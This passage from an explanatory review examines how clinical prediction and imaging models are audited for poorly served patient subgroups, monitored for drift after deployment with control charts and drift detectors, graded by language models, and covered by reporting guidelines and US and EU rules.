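3. The auditor plots the AUROC in each of these subsets and picks the largest one in which it falls below an acceptable level.
4. A second algorithm looks for simple rules, with at most three features each, that distinguish patients in that subset from everyone else.
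5. AFISP tests the AUROC of the group that each rule defines, corrects for multiple testing and discards small effects.

The researchers tested AFISP on a model they had built to resemble the Advanced Alert Monitor, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the 5% of patients for whom it performed worst. AFISP found 13 groups with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.93. The lowest was for 562 patients with both anaemia and lung disease. Nine of the groups combined at least two features, so an audit of one feature at a time would have missed them.

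AFISP misses some poorly performing groups. An exhaustive search of 34,716 combinations of up to two features found 748, including all 13 that AFISP found. But many of the 748 overlapped heavily, and an expert would have to review them all. In simulations with one planted group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP found it 83% of the time. AFISP is much faster when there are many features.

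Most of the 13 groups consist of very sick patients, such as those with sepsis or respiratory failure. As with the sepsis model, that alone could lower the AUROC even if the model has no fault. But adding training data from patients with anaemia and lung disease raised the AUROC in that group, which is some evidence of a real fault.

The significance tests are less convincing, partly because AFISP found and tested the groups in the same data. The paper also reports a p value below 0.0001 for every group, even though one group's 95% interval reached 0.95, above the acceptable level of 0.944. This could happen if the test treated 100 random resamples as independent observations, which was also a weakness of the mammogram audit.

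### Clustering X-rays

Images have no ready-made features for building rules, so another approach groups them by appearance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applied it to a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. A general-purpose image model first turned each X-ray into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then used those numbers and the heart model's predictions, but not the diagnoses, to sort 22,263 X-rays into 15 groups. The researchers assigned 22,281 separate test X-rays to the same groups, measured the heart model's performance in each group and looked for recorded traits that were unusually common in it.

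| | Recorded groups | Groups found by clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |

The researchers conclude that clustering reveals larger disparities than the usual breakdowns. But in the group with an accuracy of 0.61, the model called nearly every X-ray positive, giving a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. The group's most distinctive trait was the model's own positive predictions. In any group made up only of positive predictions, accuracy equals the positive predictive value.

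The overall results imply that about 58% of the model's positive predictions on the whole test set were correct (a PPV of 0.58), as were about 91% of its negative predictions. Splitting the test set by the model's prediction, without clustering, would therefore produce accuracies of about 0.58 and 0.91, almost the same range as the 15 groups. Four of those groups had positive or negative predictions among their distinctive traits. Among the other 11, accuracy runs from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than in the recorded groups.

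The researchers argue that differences in prevalence can't explain the disparities, because sensitivity and AUROC also varied. But sorting patients by the model's predictions affects those measures too. A group with mostly negative predictions must have low sensitivity, and a group with a narrow range of scores tends to have a low AUROC.

An earlier paper by the same team supports this explanation. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that the performance gaps widened when predictions were given more weight in the clustering. In one group of 738 skin lesions, 17 of them malignant, a model's accuracy was only 5%, as one would expect if the clustering had collected the model's false alarms.

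The method can still find real groups. When the researchers added two artificial marks to X-rays, it separated all four combinations without any information about the marks. In the real X-rays, it found a group on which the model performed poorly and in which pacemakers were common. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on X-rays with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test X-rays had pacemaker annotations, so this improvement could be due to chance.

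Recorded traits can also be a poor guide to who is in a cluster. Sensitivity was 10% in one cluster with many men who had a high body mass index, and the researchers suggest sending similar patients for manual assessment. But sensitivity was 47% among all morbidly obese patients and 48% among all men, about the same as for all patients. Selecting patients by weight and sex would therefore mostly fail to identify those for whom the model performs poorly.

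### Confirming a group on fresh data

A search for subgroups in which a model performs poorly tends to exaggerate the gaps it finds, because it selects the groups with the worst measured results. If 100 groups of 50 cases all have a true sensitivity of 80%, the worst will have a measured sensitivity of around 65%. If that group's sensitivity were measured again on new patients, it would probably be about 80%.

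To confirm a performance gap in a group found by searching, an auditor should fix the group's definition, the performance measure and the threshold before looking at new patients. These patients should come from a later period and ideally from another hospital, with enough cases to detect the smallest clinically important gap. Because the auditor is now testing only one group, there is no need to correct for all the groups in the original search.

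Testing on new data removes the effect of chance, but not a gap caused by how the group was formed. The X-ray researchers measured performance on separate images, and the group of positive predictions still had low accuracy, as it would in any new sample. When they repeated the clustering with an image model trained on medical data, many of the groups changed, but one group of positive predictions again had an accuracy of 0.61.

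An auditor can check for this with the controlled comparison that Pfohl and colleagues recommend, comparing patients who have the same model score. If these patients have the disease equally often inside and outside the group, the group only reflects the model's own predictions. Controlling for the image itself would be less useful, because Pfohl and colleagues show that when the inputs almost completely separate the groups, controlling for those inputs accounts for any gap between the groups in the best possible model.

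Clinicians should also look at the records or images to see whether the patients share something recognisable. AFISP's rules make this easier, since another hospital can apply "anaemia and lung disease" to its own records. But that group made up only 0.9% of the stays, so a hospital with 10,000 stays a year would need about six years to collect another 562 such patients.

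## Methods for monitoring a model after deployment

A hospital may need years of records to confirm that a model performs poorly in one small group, but it needs to know much sooner if the model has stopped working. Some checks can start on the first day, and others must wait until patients' outcomes are known.

| Signal | When the hospital has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as ages, test results and missing values | At once | Can change without any loss of performance |
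| Predicted risks and alert rate | At once | Can stay the same while patients' true risks change |
| Overrides | Within hours | Clinicians may be wrong to dismiss an alert |
| Agreement with the radiologist's report | Within hours or days | The radiologist may have accepted the model's error |
| Sensitivity, PPV and calibration | After the outcome, such as 30 days for readmission | Treatment may have changed the outcome |

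*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, says hospitals can't measure sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value in real time. It suggests using the radiologist's final report as a proxy for ground truth. This works best if the radiologist writes the report before seeing the model's output.

### Why a change in the inputs may be harmless

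In the earlier blood test example, the risk was 5% for patients with a normal result and 40% for those with an abnormal result. If the hospital admits twice as many patients with abnormal results, the inputs and the alert rate will change a lot, but every predicted risk will still be correct. Predictions can also become less accurate while the inputs stay the same, for example when better care makes fewer alerts correct.

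Experiments on real X-rays, including some from the start of the covid-19 pandemic, also found that tracking a model's performance and monitoring its inputs are not interchangeable. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports that tracking performance was a poor way to detect changes in the images, and that detecting such changes depended heavily on the number of images. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* argues for using changes in the inputs as an early warning. The radiology societies take a sensible middle position, in which the hospital tests the model again when its equipment or patients change.

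Some teams also chart how much each input contributes to the predictions. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) warn in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that a rising contribution may only mean that more patients have extreme values of that input, even if the input has become less useful for predicting the outcome.

### A control chart, step by step

Once outcomes are known, the hospital has to distinguish a real decline in the model's performance from chance variation. Factories have long used control charts for this kind of problem. These charts plot a running statistic and trigger an alarm when it crosses a limit. One common type is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart.

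Suppose a model normally misses 20% of cases, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a miss double, which would mean missing 33%. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, give the formulas for a version that suits this task:

Weight for a missed case = ln[R ÷ (1 − p + R × p)]

Weight for a detected case = ln[1 ÷ (1 − p + R × p)]

New total = old total + weight, or zero if that is negative

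p is the usual miss rate, and R is the factor by which the odds of a miss must rise for the chart to be designed to detect it. With p at 0.2 and R at 2, each miss adds 0.51 and each detected case subtracts 0.18. The hospital sets the limit at 2.

| Case | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | 0.51 |
| 3 | Detected | 0.33 |
| 4 | Missed | 0.84 |
| 5 | Missed | 1.35 |
| 6 | Detected | 1.17 |
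| 7 | Missed | 1.68 |
| 8 | Missed | 2.19 (alarm) |

The total never falls below zero because a long run of good results could otherwise push it so low that later misses would go unnoticed. An annual average can hide misses in the same way, since good results in spring can offset bad ones in autumn.

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. Sibanda and Sibanda used simulation to measure this trade-off for a chart tracking newborns in poor condition, defined by a low Apgar score five minutes after birth. Among babies of first-time mothers at a hospital in Bristol, England, the usual rate was 0.6%, and the aim was to detect a rise to 0.9%.

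| Limit | Average births before a false alarm | Average births before a real rise is detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,730 | 710 |
| 1.5 | 4,420 | 1,300 |

The study included about 2,000 such births in 2005. With the lower limit, the hospital would detect a real rise after about four months on average, but would also get a false alarm nearly every year. With the higher limit, false alarms would be more than two years apart, but detection would take about eight months. The delays are long because the outcome is rare. Even at the higher rate, 710 births include only about six babies with a low score.

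When Sibanda and Sibanda ran the chart on the stored records for 2005, it raised two alarms among first-time mothers, after 755 and 1,387 births. Chance could easily explain one. But across all mothers in the study, 27 babies had low scores that year, about ten more than expected, so a real rise is likely. Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking the data for errors before looking for any other cause of an alarm.

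For a clinical prediction model, p can be each patient's predicted risk, and the chart then tracks outcomes instead of misses. It tests whether the outcome has become more common than the model predicts. A second chart can test whether the outcome has become less common than predicted, as happened with EuroSCORE. A single chart for the whole hospital can fail to show errors that cancel out between patient groups, but separate charts each cover fewer patients and together produce more false alarms.

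### Choosing the data for an update

If the hospital updates the model after an alarm, it has to choose which records to use. Records from before the change would train the model on the old pattern, but the most recent week may have too few patients.

A calibration-drift detector from Vanderbilt University is designed to solve both problems. Davis (2019), in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, developed its parts, and the team published the detector in 2020. It works in three steps:

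1. The software keeps a calibration curve, which estimates the true risk for each predicted risk. It adjusts the curve slightly whenever a patient's outcome becomes known.
2. It records the gap between each new prediction and the curve, and keeps a window of recent gaps.
3. It compares older and newer gaps within the window. If the newer ones are clearly larger, it raises an alarm, drops the older records and offers the newer ones for updating the model.

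*One or two things we know about concept drift* explains how ADWIN, a popular method of this kind, identifies when the change happened. ADWIN tries every split of the window and picks the one with the largest difference between the two averages, after adjusting for how much the averages vary by chance. Suppose the average calibration gap over ten weeks is 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 6, 7, 6 and 7 percentage points. Splitting after week 6 gives averages of 2.3 and 6.5, a larger difference than any other split. The hospital would therefore update the model with patients from weeks 7 to 10.

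Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) reports that the detector was highly accurate on simulated data, where the records it selected came mostly from after the change. Davis also developed a test that recommends a simple recalibration of the model unless a more complex update would perform better.

The window of recent patients selected for updating a model may still be too small. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes this trade-off between recent data and sample size for covid-19 patients, whose care changed quickly. Each update used the latest 2,000 patients.

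Davis argues that fixed updating schedules are inadequate because models drift at different speeds. But *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration did better than other strategies and depended least on the schedule and window size. A hospital without a drift detector could therefore do reasonably well by recalibrating often, if it has enough outcomes. Neither approach solves the feedback problem, because the newest records are also the ones the model's alerts have affected.

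### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a method that, unlike the Vanderbilt detector, can raise an alarm without outcome data. They used records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks.

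Comparing all 91 of the model's inputs directly would be difficult, so the researchers compared its outputs for two sets of patients and used a statistical test to decide whether the two sets of outputs came from the same distribution. They tried several methods on artificial changes and chose the one that worked best.

The detector found differences between younger and older patients, and among patients from nursing homes. It also raised an alarm when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, one for heart strain and one for blood clots. But it found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, so a change that sounds important may hardly affect a model's predictions.

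Detecting a shift also depended on the length of the time window. The researchers found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one period, but when they used 14-day windows, they found one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

Some of the changes coincided with large losses in performance for particular groups of patients. After the change in heart-strain tests, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. When a model trained at community hospitals was used at academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or over. It rose by 0.07 among younger patients, but another measure got worse for them.

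The researchers then simulated retraining between March 2019 and August 2020. Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Using the previous 60 days of data worked best. That window was chosen partly to allow time for outcomes to arrive, because retraining, unlike the detector, requires them.

The paper reports that retraining improved the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. This is hard to believe because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model's would have been 0.56 at most, yet its AUROC in the main groups of diagnoses was between 0.75 and 0.87. The researchers also seem to have chosen the retraining settings using the same period in which they measured the gain, which would exaggerate it. The study is better evidence that retraining helped than of the size of the gain.

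Monitoring only a model's predictions won't reveal when better care has lowered patients' risks without changing their records, so a hospital would still need to check calibration once outcomes are known.

### Finding which patients lost the most

An alarm for the whole hospital doesn't identify the patients for whom the model has got worse. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a method called SHIFT to find them and suggest a cause. It relies on splitting a change in performance into two parts:

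Change in error rate = change due to the mix of patients + change due to different outcomes in similar patients

Suppose the blood test model is wrong for 5% of patients with normal results and 60% of those with abnormal ones. At first, 20% of patients have abnormal results, so the overall error rate is 16%. Later, 40% have abnormal results and the model is wrong for 70% of them, so the overall error rate is 31%. If only the share of abnormal results had changed, the rate would be 27%. That change therefore accounts for 11 points of the rise, and the change in outcomes among patients with abnormal results accounts for the other 4.

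SHIFT looks for subgroups in which a model's performance has dropped. The user first sets the smallest group and the smallest drop that matter. The software searches part of the data for a group that exceeds these thresholds, then tests that group on the rest, so that it doesn't use the same records to find and confirm the group. If the test is significant, SHIFT looks for variables that could explain the drop.

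Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a readmission model trained at an academic hospital and used at a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves people with low incomes or no insurance. Accuracy was 6.1% lower at the safety-net hospital overall, but 15.4% lower in a subgroup containing 42% of its patients. The number of previous emergency visits was the leading explanation for both parts of the change. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the loss due to the mix of patients was no longer significant. Retraining the model could have hidden this mistake.

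In another test, on census data about health insurance, the researchers updated a model only for the affected subgroup and variables. Its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.75, compared with 0.73 when they retrained it for everyone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

SHIFT also needs a lot of data. In simulations with 8,000 records from each setting, it detected 94% of harmful changes in the mix of patients but only 56% of harmful changes in outcomes. The best competing tests detected 46% and 26%, respectively. SHIFT keeps a possible explanation unless the data contradict it, so many wrong explanations would remain in a small dataset.

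### Should hospitals use formal tests?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that monitoring is too often manual and sporadic, so that clinicians may notice a decline only after patients have suffered. They want hospitals to use tests with known error rates, and to ask two questions separately:

- Have the data changed?
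- Has performance fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance?

The tolerance is important because a large hospital can find a statistically significant fall in performance that is too small to matter. Testing every month raises the same problem as testing many groups. At the 5% level, 12 independent monthly tests would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control false alarms across many tests, but they acknowledge that scarce outcomes and large numbers of inputs remain unsolved problems.

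In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) objects that statistical significance doesn't measure harm, and proposes tracking calibration error and the average harm in the worst 5% of failures. In his simulated example, the AUROC stays at about 0.83 over a year while calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12. This is a good argument against relying on one test before launch. It doesn't conflict with Dolin and colleagues' proposal, because a hospital could apply their second test to calibration error, with a tolerance based on harm.

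### When treatment changes the outcomes

All these methods can go wrong when clinicians act on a model's warnings and prevent the events it predicts. A hospital can estimate how accurate the warnings would have been without treatment, but this requires either assumptions or untreated patients.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, half of them very ill, and treatment halves a patient's risk.

| | Very ill | Less ill | All flagged |
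|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Risk without treatment | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Patients treated | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Patients not treated | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Events among those not treated | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The PPV without treatment would be 40%, but the hospital's records would show only 24%. Using only the untreated patients gives 27%, which is still too low because doctors treated most of the very ill patients. To correct for this, the hospital can give more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. One in ten very ill patients and half of the less ill patients went untreated, so each untreated patient counts as ten in the first group and as two in the second. The weighted number of events is 30 × 10 + 50 × 2 = 400 out of 1,000, which gives the correct 40%.

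This method fails if doctors choose whom to treat using information that is not in the records, and the hospital can't check this from the records alone. It also fails if doctors treat every very ill patient, because no untreated patients are left to represent that group. If only a few are left untreated, a small number of events can change the estimate. In the example, three more events among the 50 untreated very ill patients would raise the estimated PPV by 3 points.

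Alternatively, the hospital could choose patients for standard care at random. If it held out 50 of the 1,000, it could estimate the PPV to within about 14 points either way, but about ten patients would have an event that treatment would have prevented. Holding out 200 would narrow the margin to about 7 points, but about 40 patients would have a preventable event. That could be acceptable if the treatment were a follow-up appointment of uncertain value, but not if it were antibiotics for sepsis.

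Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared these approaches in simulations of a readmission model. High-risk patients could get a follow-up appointment within five days. The researchers tested three kinds of CUSUM chart, each with ordinary records and with randomised treatment:

- A chart of average predictive values is easy to interpret but was often slow to detect a decline.
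- A chart of predictive values in chosen subgroups can be faster when the decline affects one of those groups, but it needs more data at the start.
- A chart of whether predictions are too extreme in any subgroup was consistently the most sensitive. It is harder to interpret, and it may raise an alarm because the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

Another chart ignored the effect of treatment. When the model got worse for everyone, this chart was the fastest to detect the decline, but only because treatment had already made the model's PPV look low. In some other situations it was among the slowest.

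Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients who got the appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients who didn't, because randomisation left fewer patients without one. For this model, Feng and colleagues favour the third kind of chart with ordinary records. This approach needs neither randomisation nor a preliminary study of how doctors choose treatments, but it still assumes that the records contain everything that influenced those choices.

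A simpler option is to follow only the patients who received standard care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) found that this has the most power to detect a decline when doctors' treatment choices don't exclude from this group the patients for whom the model has got much worse. It also found that a hospital can ignore the effect of treatment if it compares patients with the same findings and the bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. This bias may change after a launch, when clinicians are still learning how far to trust the model.

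### When another model grades the output

A clinical note written by a language model has no single correct version to compare it with, and clinicians can't read every note, so developers use a second language model to grade the notes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the grader is unreliable or changes.

A grader's results can depend heavily on its instructions. In one audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A vendor can also update the model behind the grader without changing the product's name. A hospital that saw the measured error rate rise after such an update might wrongly blame the tool that writes the notes.

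To tell the two apart, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend regularly rescoring a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled. If the scores change, the grader has changed. But a fixed set can't show whether the grader still works on current patients, so clinicians also need to review a random sample of new notes without seeing the grades. If they find more errors while the grades stay the same, the grader is missing a new problem.

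One paper proposes using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians and the grader disagree, but its own example shows a weakness. In each of two sets of 100 notes, the grader disagrees with clinicians on about ten, missing five unsafe notes and raising five false alarms. Unsafe notes are common in one set, and the grader catches 90% of them. The other set has only five unsafe notes, and the grader misses them all. A chart of total disagreement would look the same for both sets, so a hospital would do better to chart missed unsafe notes separately.

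In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, graders across eight designs were good at detecting added or altered facts but little better than chance at noticing removed facts. A note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care for chest pain could therefore pass. If developers then choose the version of the tool that gets the best grades, such omissions may become more common while the grades improve. Abou Mrad and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether their recommendations are practical or beneficial.

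### Repeating local validation

External validation tests a model on patients from other places, usually once and before most hospitals adopt it. Local validation tests the model on patients at the hospital that will use it, and the hospital can repeat it on a schedule and after any major change, such as new scanners or a new version of the model. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate medical AI, argues that even strong external validation can't guarantee long-term safety. It recommends monitoring the model's inputs and predicted risks until patient outcomes are known, then validating the model again on recent patients, with separate results for subgroups.

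Local results are more useful than an external study for choosing a threshold. The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to reach the same sensitivity, so no single study could have given the right threshold for all of them. Repeating the test also reduces the risk of judging a model on an unrepresentative year. The suicide-attempt score, for example, looked well calibrated in 2021 but not in the surveys before and after.

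Sample size limits how often a hospital can revalidate a model. If deterioration were as common as it was for Stanford's deterioration alert, a hospital with 10,000 stays a year could estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points about once a year for all patients together, and much less often for each subgroup. Control charts can give some warning between validations, and similar hospitals could pool their subgroup results.

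When a hospital uses a model, treatment prompted by the model's alerts may change the outcomes against which its performance is measured. External validation on new data from a hospital that doesn't use the model avoids this effect, so it can help to show whether a fall in measured performance comes from the model or from the treatment it prompted.

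## What developers report and what rules require

A hospital validating a model on its own patients would usually start with the developer's results. These rarely break performance down by patient group, and for many devices the public documents don't give even an overall figure.

### What the surveys found

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and publishes a summary of the evidence for each. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% gave any information on race or ethnicity, 0.9% on socioeconomic status and 19.4% on age. (The abstract implies 18.4% for age, which is probably why other papers say "under 19%".)

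These figures are easy to misread because they count summaries that describe the patients, not summaries that report how well the device worked for each group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, for example, cites the age figure as the share of devices that report on "age subgroups". But a summary could give the ages of all the test patients and still report only one sensitivity for everyone.

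Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, did count how many summaries reported performance by subgroup, for almost the same devices. They found 60 of 691 (8.7%). Of those 60, 49 gave results by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. The share reporting subgroup performance rose from 2.5% of devices authorised before 2021 to 19.3% of later ones. Overall results were often missing too, with only 24% of summaries giving a sensitivity and 6% an AUROC. The median sample size, where given, was 300 patients, which is too few for most breakdowns.

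The counts also vary between research teams. Muralidharan and colleagues found patient demographics in 22.1% of the summaries, while Lin and colleagues found them in 4.5%. The newest figure is from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), in which Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues found information on race or ethnicity for 15.5% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Some of the apparent rise from 3.6% may therefore come from differences in how teams read the summaries, though Lin and colleagues also found an improvement when they applied one method to both periods.

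Journal articles describe patients more often but seldom break down the results. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of radiology products. Of these, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age or race. Only 77 also reported the product's performance in those groups, and there was no clear increase over the years.

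Walston and colleagues also calculated how much an overall figure can hide. Suppose a product's sensitivity is 84% and women make up 47% of the cases. If every missed case were a woman, the sensitivity for women would be 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.47, or 66%. For a group with 14% of the cases, it could be zero. These are worst cases, not estimates. (The paper uses each group's share of patients, but the share of cases is what matters for sensitivity.)

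Reporting is no better in Japan. According to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, none of the products it covered that were approved in Japan came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three had results by equipment manufacturer. One lung nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. A hospital can use such a breakdown to see how a product performed on the makes of scanner it owns.

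Clinical trials don't make up for this missing information. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the FDA-cleared devices to registered trials, and nine of those trials reported any subgroup analysis. The title's claim that only three devices were tested on patient outcomes is probably too strong, because the researchers found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any not linked there.

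The FDA may also have seen evidence that it didn't publish. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, point out that manufacturers also submit confidential material, so a public summary without subgroup results doesn't prove that reviewers ignored subgroup performance. Hospitals don't have access to that material, though, so they can't use it.

### The 63 fairness metrics

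Researchers who do want to compare groups have too many measures to choose from. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness. Few had good supporting evidence from clinical data. Few researchers seem to use these metrics. None of the 45 prominent papers on heart disease and covid-19 models covered in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* evaluated one.

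Matos and colleagues sorted the metrics by how far they would recommend them.

| What the metric compares across groups | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended | It measures ranking alone |
| Calibration error | Use with caution | It needs a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | Can be useful if reported together | Both depend on the threshold, which may be arbitrary |
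| Net benefit | Particularly relevant, but needs more testing | It weighs benefits against harms at a clinically meaningful threshold |
| Accuracy or F1 score | Inadvisable | A wrong model can score better than the correct one |

The recommendation of the AUROC needs some qualification because both equal and unequal AUROCs can mislead. Matos and colleagues advise against using Kallus and Zhou's cross-group AUROC for now because they see no clear motivation or thorough clinical validation for it. The lack of validation is a fair criticism, but the Framingham results make the motivation clear enough.

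Their most useful advice is to set a minimum acceptable performance for every group rather than insist on equality. A fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 may have very different consequences from an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.60. They also note that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics, even though the groups are often small.

### What the guidelines leave out

The main checklist for published studies of prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, which has 27 main items (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). Under one item, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups", but they decide which subgroups are key. Another item covers differences between hospitals, but only if the researchers examined them.

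The checklist has items for the dates of the data, the model's intended users and the expertise they need. No item covers whether performance changed over the years or how well clinicians did with the model. A separate checklist for abstracts includes overall performance but not subgroup results, so researchers can comply by reporting a single AUROC in the abstract, which is the part of the paper that most people read.

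The other guidelines have different purposes and gaps.

| Guideline | Purpose | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting studies that develop or test a prediction model | Results over time and with users |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging the risk of bias in such studies | Time and users |
| STARD-AI | Reporting the accuracy of AI diagnostic tests | Time and users |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting early clinical studies, including safety and human factors | Long-term change |
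| FUTURE-AI | Principles for trustworthy medical AI, from design to use | Detail on what to report |

The PROBAST+AI tool has 34 questions, 16 on developing a model and 18 on evaluating it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. The questions cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes and analysis. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* adds that the tool has criteria for algorithmic bias and for how well the data represent patients. The tool therefore helps with assessing subgroups, but a study with no results from real users could still get a good rating.

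The principles in FUTURE-AI include fairness, traceability and usability, which roughly correspond to patient subgroups, change over time and the clinicians who use the model. But Matos and colleagues find that FUTURE-AI and TRIPOD+AI both treat fairness with "minimal specificity". A developer could also follow TRIPOD+AI when testing a model on stored data and DECIDE-AI during its first months in a clinic without ever publishing results on how it performs years later.

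### Official requirements in the US and Europe

In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators issued guiding principles for machine learning devices. According to Lui and Wang, these include testing performance in subgroups and monitoring models after release, but they are not legal requirements. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Lin and colleagues note that this pathway has fewer requirements for later surveillance than the FDA's strictest one. Only 9% of the summaries that Muralidharan and colleagues read included a prospective study of the device after its release.

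The FDA also lets manufacturers agree updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely effects. A plan might allow yearly retraining as long as sensitivity stays above 85% in each of five named groups. Almarie and colleagues found such plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. These plans cover changes to the model, so they don't by themselves address changes in the patients when the model stays the same.

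Many prediction tools in health record software have reached hospitals without FDA authorisation. A separate US rule, HTI-1, covers some of them. Since January 2025 it has required vendors of certified record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including measures of validity and fairness in test data. Vendors may mark some items, such as fairness in outside data, as unavailable. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements.

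The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements, but most of them may never apply directly to medical devices. The Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent assessment before sale. The instructions for these devices must state their accuracy and, where appropriate, their performance for specific groups. Manufacturers must also design the devices so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, and must monitor them after sale. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. A month later it proposed that most of the duties should no longer apply to medical devices directly. The EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

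A hospital that wants to rely on HTI-1 or the AI Act should check the current text, because proposed changes to both would reduce or delay what it could demand from a vendor.

### Model cards and surgical video

A model card is a short document that comes with a model and describes its intended use, its test data and its performance. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 and recommended giving results for separate groups and for combinations of traits. The HTI-1 disclosures are similar. A card can only describe tests already done, so one written at release won't show later drift or how a particular hospital's staff use the model.

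In surgical AI, where results come from video, averaging over frames can also mislead. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, asked 92 experts to identify common mistakes in testing it. One of their three categories is aggregation and reporting. In one example, software outlines surgical instruments in each frame. Its average score over all frames hides much worse performance in the two most important and complex phases of the operation, so a surgeon would need the score for each phase.

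Frames from one operation also resemble each other, so they are not independent evidence. An hour of video at 25 frames a second contains 90,000 frames from one patient. Reinke and colleagues found that ignoring this dependence can make results look more certain than they are and change which algorithm ranks best. The same caution applies to a sepsis model that scores each patient every 15 minutes.

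### A sample report

A hospital could fit the most important breakdowns on one page. Each row in this blank example covers a site, a patient group, a period or a way of using the model.

| Row | Patients | Cases | Threshold | Sensitivity (95% CI) | PPV (95% CI) | Predicted ÷ observed cases (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | | | | | | |
| Site: largest campus | | | | | | |
| Site: smallest campus | | | | | | |
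| Group: admitted from the emergency department | | | | | | |
| Group: aged over 80 | | | | | | |
| Group: ethnicity not recorded | | | | | | |
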